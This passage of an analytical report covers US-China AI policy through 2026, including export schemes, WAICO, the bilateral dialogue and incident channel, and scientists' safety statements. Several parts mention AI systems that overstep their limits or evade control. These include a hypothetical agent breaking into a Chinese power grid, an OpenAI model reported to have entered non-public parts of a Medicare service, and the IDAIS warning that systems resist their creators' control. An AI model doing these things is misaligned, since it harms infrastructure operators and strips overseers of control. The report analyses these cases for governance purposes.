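
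The Chinese plan avoids mentioning any other country, as Just Security points out, but its call to remove technology barriers is plainly aimed at American export controls. The American plan recommends using tariffs and the foreign direct product rule even against allies if they sell China what American companies may not, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that partners appear in the American plan mostly as potential customers or obstacles.

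Each government was promoting what it had to offer. American companies lead in chips and closed models. They can sell both, and Washington can withhold the chips. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which cost almost nothing to share, but they need technology that other countries withhold. The American plan also called for the United States to have leading open models, a goal it has so far failed to meet.

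### Selling American AI abroad

On the day the plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help companies export "full-stack" AI packages, which include chips, data, models, security and applications. For example, a foreign health ministry could buy an assistant for its hospitals together with the computers and the model that run it.

The department asked for public comments in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and took proposals from April to June 2026. It received 78, three times its forecast (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). It named the first 33 groups of companies on 16 November, the same day it released the rule on renting chips to Chinese customers. American diplomats will offer foreign governments a "menu" of the packages. The packages that buyers choose get diplomatic support, faster export reviews and priority referrals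 for federal financing (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would make anyway. The list of winners does little to dispel that worry. One of them, the software company Salesforce, says governments in more than 30 countries already use its technology. A faster licence helps a company most when it already has a buyer. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack. This is more practical but makes it even harder to tell what the programme adds.

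Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025, is a declaration on supply by countries that provide the minerals, machines and chips behind AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed it, said in June 2026 that new signatories would bring it to 24 members (Tao, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, 2026). The most important recruit was the Netherlands, home of ASML, though tension continued over the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to make allies follow American limits on chipmaking equipment (Martindale, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, 2026). Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, attended the June summit without signing the declaration (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026).

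So far Pax Silica is mostly a statement of intent, and the European Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding. Washington committed $50 million in foreign aid at the summit, according to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). That would buy only about 1,000 of Nvidia's better chips with their servers. In August the State Department also launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods between members, which may matter more to companies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)). France, the loudest European critic, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". That quotation comes from Euronews, as cited in Tao's article in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in repeating it.

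### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main international project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific leaders on 1 November, two days after he met Trump in Busan. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)).

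Asia Times reported that, according to Chinese commentators, Washington wanted AI talks because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference. These nations are almost certainly WAICO's founders other than China. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists them as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries. The "partnerships" are therefore signatures on one treaty, and there is no sign of 28 separate deals to share chips or models.

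WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It was not yet fully operating. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America build and govern AI. China's published descriptions of WAICO list no power to inspect companies or approve models, so it looks much more like a development agency than a regulator.

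Its usefulness will depend on what China contributes. A separate Chinese plan from July 2026 promises international cooperation in eight areas, including access to computing power (Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026)). But China is short of AI chips and is unlikely to give many away. Open-weight models and training for engineers are more believable offers.

The two projects have not divided the world into blocs. Kazakhstan was among the countries Helberg announced for Pax Silica in June, and its deputy prime minister signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Neither membership prevents a country from running Chinese models on American chips, which may be the cheapest combination for many countries.

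### Paris and the United Nations

China had already presented itself as the more cooperative power at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that onerous regulation would mean "paralyzing" one of the most promising technologies in generations, a line the American plan later quoted. Britain didn't sign either, partly because it thought the declaration didn't adequately address national security, so signing was a poor measure of how seriously a government took the dangers of AI.

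In 2024, the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI. By April 2025, however, their policy statements disagreed on subjects including the UN's role, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise research on AI. China's action plan had endorsed both a month earlier. In September Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay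 voting against.

Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* says one could call the administration's attitude to such bodies hostile. That is fair for the UN but too strong in general, since the United States endorsed the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi, in the same month as the vote. China doesn't endorse every declaration either, and both countries declined to back one on military AI at a meeting in Spain that same February.

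China gives up little by supporting the UN bodies. They can advise and discuss but cannot order anyone to do anything, and the panel's remit excludes military AI. The General Assembly also suits China because developing countries, which it is courting, have most of the votes there. China's support may still be sincere, but accepting limits on its own developers would have been better evidence of restraint.

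### AI Plus and China's domestic rules

The State Council set out the domestic side of Chinese policy in its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, which call for the use of AI throughout science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices are more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines include no method for measuring adoption, and a phone with a built-in assistant could presumably count, so officials may find the targets easy to meet on paper.

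Chinese companies face more binding rules on AI than American ones. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk and checks a random sample of 1,000 answers, of which at least 900 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

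The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and false information, but not a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model can resist attacks. DeepSeek has to follow these rules for its chatbot in China, yet CAISI's testers easily bypassed its models' safeguards. The American government has no comparable approval process, though the American plan led CAISI to test Chinese models for political bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party claims as American models did.

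Chinese policy has since paid more attention to the dangers that worry American researchers. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. That month a government-backed committee published a new version of its voluntary AI safety framework, which covers loss of human control and AI help with weapons. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI. Patent officials also gave AI its own section in their review guidelines that month, as part of stricter ethics checks (CGTN (2025)).

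The change is clearest in the statement from the Shanghai conference of July 2026. The 2025 plan had discussed safety in general terms, but Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) warned that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It asked leading companies to develop these models "with prudence", said AI must stay under human control, and called for limits on what AI agents may decide for themselves. The statement is not binding, but it shows that Chinese officials were willing to discuss frontier risks in public shortly before the two governments began official talks on AI.

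### Is China racing toward human-level AI?

Many people in Washington assume that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Helberg made this claim in November 2024, when he sat on a congressional commission on China. The commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have long argued that Chinese AGI research is serious, and that much of it uses approaches other than large language models, such as imitating the brain.

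Others think China's main aim is to use AI widely. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on applying existing AI. Jake Sullivan takes a similar view. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that China's greatest advantage "was never about building the largest model", according to Asia Times. He pointed instead to its many factories and cost-conscious business owners. A month later, however, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large model.

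Official texts mostly support the second view. AI Plus is about adoption, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be oriented toward applications. The Politburo did call in 2023 for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT. China's action plan doesn't mention AGI, but this is weak evidence because the American plan doesn't either. The American plan also says that slow adoption, rather than a lack of models, may be holding AI back.

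Chinese companies are much more openly ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that AGI is the company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI only a step towards superintelligence that could improve itself. Such statements help to attract investors and researchers, so they are weak evidence of what the companies intend. But training models as large as Kimi K3 is expensive, and a company that wanted only to automate factories would hardly need to do it.

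The national AI investment fund that China set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone promised to spend over three years. The fund is small for a state-led effort to reach AGI quickly. China's total spending is also low, but this is weaker evidence of its aims because Chinese companies cannot buy all the chips they want.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's H200 is better evidence of its views on AGI, because Beijing could choose whether to let the chips in. It blocked most of them to protect the market for Chinese chips. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would have let in every H200 it could get. But Beijing did let leading developers buy some for training, and a country preparing for a long race would also want its own chip industry.

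The Chinese government is therefore probably not running a crash programme for AGI, though several of its leading companies are trying to build it with official support. The goals of wide AI use and AGI overlap more each year, because a model that can do a day of a software engineer's work is useful both to a factory and to a company trying to build AGI. Wide use isn't guaranteed. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University has argued that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it, which may be one reason Beijing felt it needed AI Plus.

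## The official AI dialogue of 2026 and its incident channel

In 2026 the United States and China opened an official dialogue on AI, two years after their single meeting in Geneva. They also agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other about a serious AI incident. Neither step requires a company to change how it trains or releases a model. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or which incidents it was for.

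| Meeting in 2026 | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, mid-May | China said Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue |
| New York, around 20 September | Trade negotiators held the first exchange, and the Americans proposed an alert system |
| Washington, 23 to 25 September | Both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent reported a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions |
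| Miami, expected in mid-December | Fourth Trump-Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit |

### Why talks became possible

The trade truce gave the two presidents a reason to keep meeting. Less than a month after Busan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected up to four Trump-Xi meetings in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Frequent meetings help a minor subject like AI get onto the agenda, because officials need something for their leaders to announce each time and a dialogue requires little of either side.

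American officials had also become more worried about what the models could do. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, only to selected partners. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their weaknesses, and that Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. None of the main negotiators had been responsible for AI policy in 2025, but by May 2026 Bessent, Washington's chief negotiator with Beijing, was dealing with AI's dangers at home.

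According to the blog post *Bessent* (2026), Bessent gave another reason on 14 May, when he told CNBC that the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was ahead, and that he doubted they would be having the same talks if China had such a lead. This may explain how the administration justified the talks to Americans, but it does not explain their timing well. The United States had also been ahead throughout 2025 and had shown no interest in a dialogue. Two months after the interview, many Americans came to believe, because of Kimi K3, that their lead had nearly gone, yet the talks went ahead.

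China's position had also changed. Its officials had reportedly shown little interest in runaway AI at Geneva, but by July 2026 the official statement from the Shanghai conference included a warning about the dangers of frontier models. It is hard to tell how far this reflected alarm about AI or a wish for calmer relations with Washington, since a dialogue serves both purposes.

According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the September agreement also followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, some of whom wanted AI development to slow down.

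### Trade negotiators take up AI

During the Beijing summit, Bessent described the planned talks as a "protocol" on best practices, to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". That aim is realistic for a closed model such as Mythos, because Anthropic decides who may use it. It is much less realistic for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone, including criminals, can download. To achieve it, Beijing would have had to tell Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek to stop releasing their best models, giving up one of China's main advantages abroad.

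There is no sign that Beijing considered this, and the September agreement does not mention the aim. British government testers have since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, is about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the protocol is too late for at least that level of ability.

Bessent also said in May that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and then "roll those out to the world". This is unlikely to have reassured Chinese officials, who in Jake Sullivan's view already saw American proposals to limit AI as traps.

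Officials said little in public over the summer, though the US Commerce Department raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. On 16 September Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). That weekend he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York.

Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two sides had discussed AI issues. On 24 September a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the talks the first dialogue on AI and said the two sides had held them under their economic and trade consultation mechanism,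 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Putting AI under the trade talks has a large advantage because those talks keep happening. The New York round was the eighth in 16 months, while the Geneva channel of 2024 met once. Bessent and He also have their presidents' attention, so they can get a decision when they need one.

The arrangement also has drawbacks. Trade negotiators would not know how to handle an AI agent loose in a power company's network. A quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could also stop the talks. In July 2024 China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, although the talks did not concern Taiwan. And because the forum is built for bargaining, Chinese negotiators can easily ask for chips in return for cooperation on safety. The AI dialogue has survived one test so far, since the Shenzhen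 meeting went ahead three days after Washington announced its rule on rented computing power.

### The September texts

Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September. The White House published its fact sheet late the next evening, and China's State Council published its own list of results on 26 September.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
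| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both countries agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | Both countries agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

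The two versions are almost the same apart from the name. The two governments' accounts of Geneva and Busan differed much more, so officials evidently negotiated the wording in advance this time. This is modest progress, but neither government can later deny having promised an incident channel.

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". On 29 September he signed an order replacing it, according to the White House. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference is harmless as long as everyone understands SI to mean AI in general. It could cause trouble if an American official decided that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely capable model, while a Chinese official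 expected to hear about any AI system that had caused serious harm.

Neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz also found it unclear what each government would have to tell the other. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces China's list, which covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, as the seventh of eight items.

Xinhua separately reported that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If both plans go ahead, there will be a civilian line for AI incidents and a military line for crises, and an AI attack on a military network could be handled through either. Unless the governments decide in advance which line to use for such an attack, officials could lose time looking for the right counterpart.

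Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two presidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The AI dialogue seems to depend on them, since almost every step so far has come during or just before a Trump-Xi meeting.

### Human control without new guardrails

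At the White House, Xi said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) interpreted the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Trump has argued that slowing AI development would help China catch up.

The contrast helps to explain why the two governments chose an incident channel, which gave Xi a visible result on safety and gave Trump one that placed no restriction on American companies. It doesn't show that China wants limits and the United States doesn't. Xi's phrase is not a binding commitment, and Moonshot released the weights of a stronger model a month later.

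Trump softened his language in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not mention these subjects, so the exchange may have been only an American hope.

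Comparing test methods could be useful because the two countries test for different things. China's compulsory checks on chatbots cover subversion and false information, but not assistance with biological weapons. American testers measure how far a model gets in a simulated attack on a company network. Each country could explain how it builds and scores a test without sharing the questions. Sharing them would be unwise because developers could train their models to pass, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge could teach some of that knowledge. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

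It isn't obvious who would do this work for the United States, given the reported troubles at CAISI.

When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi again called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together, while Trump again opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

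BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an automated news summary, reported that the two presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. An automated summary is weak evidence of an agreement between governments, and the phrase may just refer to the incident channel and the military pledge that Bessent described the next day.

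Both governments had promised another exchange no later than November. As of 17 November they had not announced a date, and by early December there was no public report of a separate session or its attendees. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation there as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Nobody outside the two governments can say whether any technical discussion of AI has taken place since September.

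### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel needs someone on duty at each end, day and night, who understands both AI and the other side's language and has the authority to wake a decision-maker. That person also needs contacts at the AI companies and the intelligence agencies. Without them, a duty officer who receives a warning about an American AI agent won't know who runs it.

The two governments also have to agree on what deserves a warning. If the threshold is too low, officials will miss important alerts among routine ones. If it is too high or too vague, they will find reasons to wait. Bessent's term "serious incident" is vague. A better rule would list events that an official can recognise quickly, such as an AI agent entering the other country's power, banking or military systems without permission, or a developer losing the ability to shut down an agent still operating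 on outside networks.

Each government needs to verify that a message really came from the other, which is harder now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. Digital signatures are the standard solution. Each government keeps a secret key and gives the other a matching public key in person. The sender's computer uses the secret key to calculate a signature from the exact text of the message. The recipient's computer checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one character. This proves who sent the message, but not that the message is true. Each message also needs a time and a serial number, so that nobody can copy a real warning and send it again during a later crisis.

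Finally, the governments need a rule requiring each side to answer a warning by a deadline. A reply within 30 minutes, even if it reads only "received, we are checking", shows the other side that someone is working on the problem. Without a deadline, the side that sent the warning can't tell whether its counterpart is investigating, is hiding something or hasn't seen the message.

A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule for AI is harder to write, because an AI incident may look like ordinary hacking, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, Washington or Beijing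 could misread a technical accident as an attack.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The best precedent is the line between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and the following year the governments set up a direct link. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written text is easier to translate carefully. Operators worked around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the Mediterranean, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American planes heading for the area were only going to help the ship. Governments would use an AI incident channel for much the same purpose, to explain an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusion.

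American experience with Chinese hotlines has been much worse. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that the few times Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers.

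The equipment worked in 2023, but Chinese officials chose not to talk, for reasons that a new line would not remove. Officers cannot easily speak to foreigners before the leadership has settled its position. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. And many Chinese strategists think that crisis hotlines make it safer for American ships and planes to operate close to China, which Beijing wants to discourage.

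The last of these objections is weaker for AI. A line for AI incidents does not help the American navy, and agents from Chinese companies could also cause an accident. The other two objections apply as much as before. An official in Beijing who learns that a Chinese agent has broken into an American bank will still have to wait for instructions, unless the leadership has approved a standard reply in advance.

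A more recent precedent, closer in subject, dates from 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for problems that arose. The arrangement faded after 2017 as relations worsened. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. The evidence from these earlier lines supports that argument. An operator who has exchanged thousands of hourly test messages will notice immediately when the other side stops replying.

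### If an agent escapes

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent overnight. The agent needs data for its task and breaks into the network that controls electricity in a Chinese province. The grid's engineers notice an intruder moving unusually fast and using an American cloud company's addresses. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report such an incident within an hour, so officials soon learn of an intrusion that looks like American preparation for a war over Taiwan.

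With a working channel, the Chinese duty officer sends a signed message listing the addresses and times and asks the Americans to stop the intrusion. The American officer acknowledges it, then has to find out whether an American spy agency is responsible and which customer was using those addresses. The agency may refuse to disclose its role, but the cloud company can look up the customer. The developer then shuts the agent down, and the American officer replies with the time of the shutdown, the systems the agent entered and any software it left behind.

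The details matter more than the apology because China can check them. If the traffic stopped at the time the Americans gave and the leftover software is where they said it would be, they evidently know what happened. That doesn't prove it was an accident, since a spy agency could provide the same details about its own operation.

A rough calculation shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate, and expect the Americans to send a prompt warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 10 percent. If no warning arrives, it rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 percent.

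The numbers are invented, but the second result is a real danger. Once both governments expect warnings, a government that stays silent looks guilty. An unstaffed channel could therefore be worse than no channel, because the other side may interpret the lack of a reply as hostile. The calculation also assumes that attackers rarely send false explanations. If they sent them as often as the victims of real accidents did, a warning would leave the estimate at 30 percent.

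That problem is serious because the two countries spy on each other. American agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power and water systems to prepare for a conflict, and China has accused the National Security Agency of hacking its national time center. A government that catches real spying will probably be told that a company's AI agent got out of control. The victim also has to reveal that it has detected the intrusion, which intelligence agencies are reluctant to do.

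Even if a government reported incidents honestly, the slowest step would probably be inside the country where the agent came from. EconoTimes describes a case from June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If a company takes three months to tell a close American ally about a breach, a hotline that can reach Beijing in minutes will not make the warning timely.

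A California law in force since January 2026 gives large developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. For the American end of the channel to work, companies would need to call the federal government within the hour. That would impose a new, though very light, obligation on American developers, which Trump has so far resisted.

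Open-weight models also limit the channel's usefulness. If a gang runs an agent based on Kimi K3.1 Pro on servers in a third country and attacks an American hospital, Moonshot cannot see or stop the attack. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models, but China could truthfully say it knew nothing about this one. That answer would not help the hospital, though it would be useful if it persuaded Washington that Beijing had not ordered the attack.

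Some incidents would move too fast for any of this. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Finding the right cloud customer could take longer. The experts therefore proposed a hotline and preventive rules, including putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over major cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

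### The nuclear and military pledges

Biden and Xi had already affirmed, at their meeting in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, which makes it the clearest statement the two countries have made together about military AI.

The Lima statement is narrow, and neither side gave up much by agreeing to it. American policy already required a human to be involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections or penalties for breaking it. It covers only the decision itself, so AI could still detect incoming missiles, assess whether an alarm is real and recommend a response, and a president who approved the recommendation would have complied.

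Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, consider this the more likely danger. They argue that existing AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up an escalating crisis and flood decision-makers with information. A person who has five minutes to decide and an AI recommendation presented as certain may be only formally in control. Keeping a human involved rules out a fully automatic launch, but it does not guarantee that the human will judge well.

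The second pledge, if it exists, would be much broader. On 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning.

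| Bessent's words | What they would allow if taken literally |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | No automatic decisions at all, even about a single target |
| AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Automatic decisions in small actions |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Automatic choice of targets once a human has ordered the operation |

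The strictest version, in which a human approves each shot, is hard to believe. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow to approve each shot, and AI will make more weapons work this way. A 2023 Pentagon directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not human approval of every target. The loosest version, in which a human only has to be involved in launching the operation, would change almost nothing. It would allow a commander to order an attack and let a thousand drones choose their own targets.

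China does not appear to have confirmed the agreement, but it hasn't denied it either. The silence is a little odd, because Beijing would have good reason to publicise an American promise that echoed Xi's repeated calls for human control. The presidents may have agreed in conversation on a general principle that Bessent then described more firmly than the Chinese would. In February 2026 both countries had declined to back a declaration on military AI at a meeting in Spain, so neither was eager to put limits in writing.

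The second pledge is currently not binding. The Lima statement has no legal force either, but Chinese and American officials can cite a text that both governments published. For military AI, there is only one official's televised account, in which he also argued that American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

The two governments will have an early chance to settle the wording at the Miami meeting. The meeting will probably focus mainly on tariffs and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January. But the governments managed to publish matching sentences about the AI dialogue in September, and a sentence on military decisions would be no longer than those.

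## Unofficial dialogues and the safety research rivals could share

Between May 2024 and September 2026, the American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI safety, but scientists, retired officials and scholars from the two countries kept meeting. Several of the ideas they discussed later appeared in official statements, though it is hard to show that this was because of the meetings. Researchers have also tried to identify which safety research the two countries could share without helping each other build more dangerous AI.

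### The scientists' statements

Four computer scientists founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the conference at which China released its AI action plan.

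In their Shanghai statement, summarised in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists warned that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and had shown a tendency to do so. Earlier statements had treated such behaviour mostly as a future danger, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The scientists wanted governments to require thorough safety testing before and after release, and countries to agree on "red lines", things that AI must never do, which outsiders could check. They also called for research on systems that are safe by design. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they had proposed specific red lines, including bans on AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, deceives its creators or helps to build weapons of mass destruction.

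The Shanghai signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. American agencies later accused StepFun and other companies of distilling American models. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also signed. None of these signatories committed their employers to anything by signing.

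The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists. Its statement predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. It calls for a legal agreement requiring developers to test models with strong hacking abilities before release and delay them if necessary. The scientists thought this especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The requirement would affect Chinese companies most, since they release the best open-weight models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 three months after the meeting. Neither government has publicly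 taken up the proposal.

### Brookings, Tsinghua and other meetings

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, heads the American group. The two sides had met 11 times by January 2025, according to Xu (2025). They meet in neutral countries, and two foundations were funding the dialogue as of 2024, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

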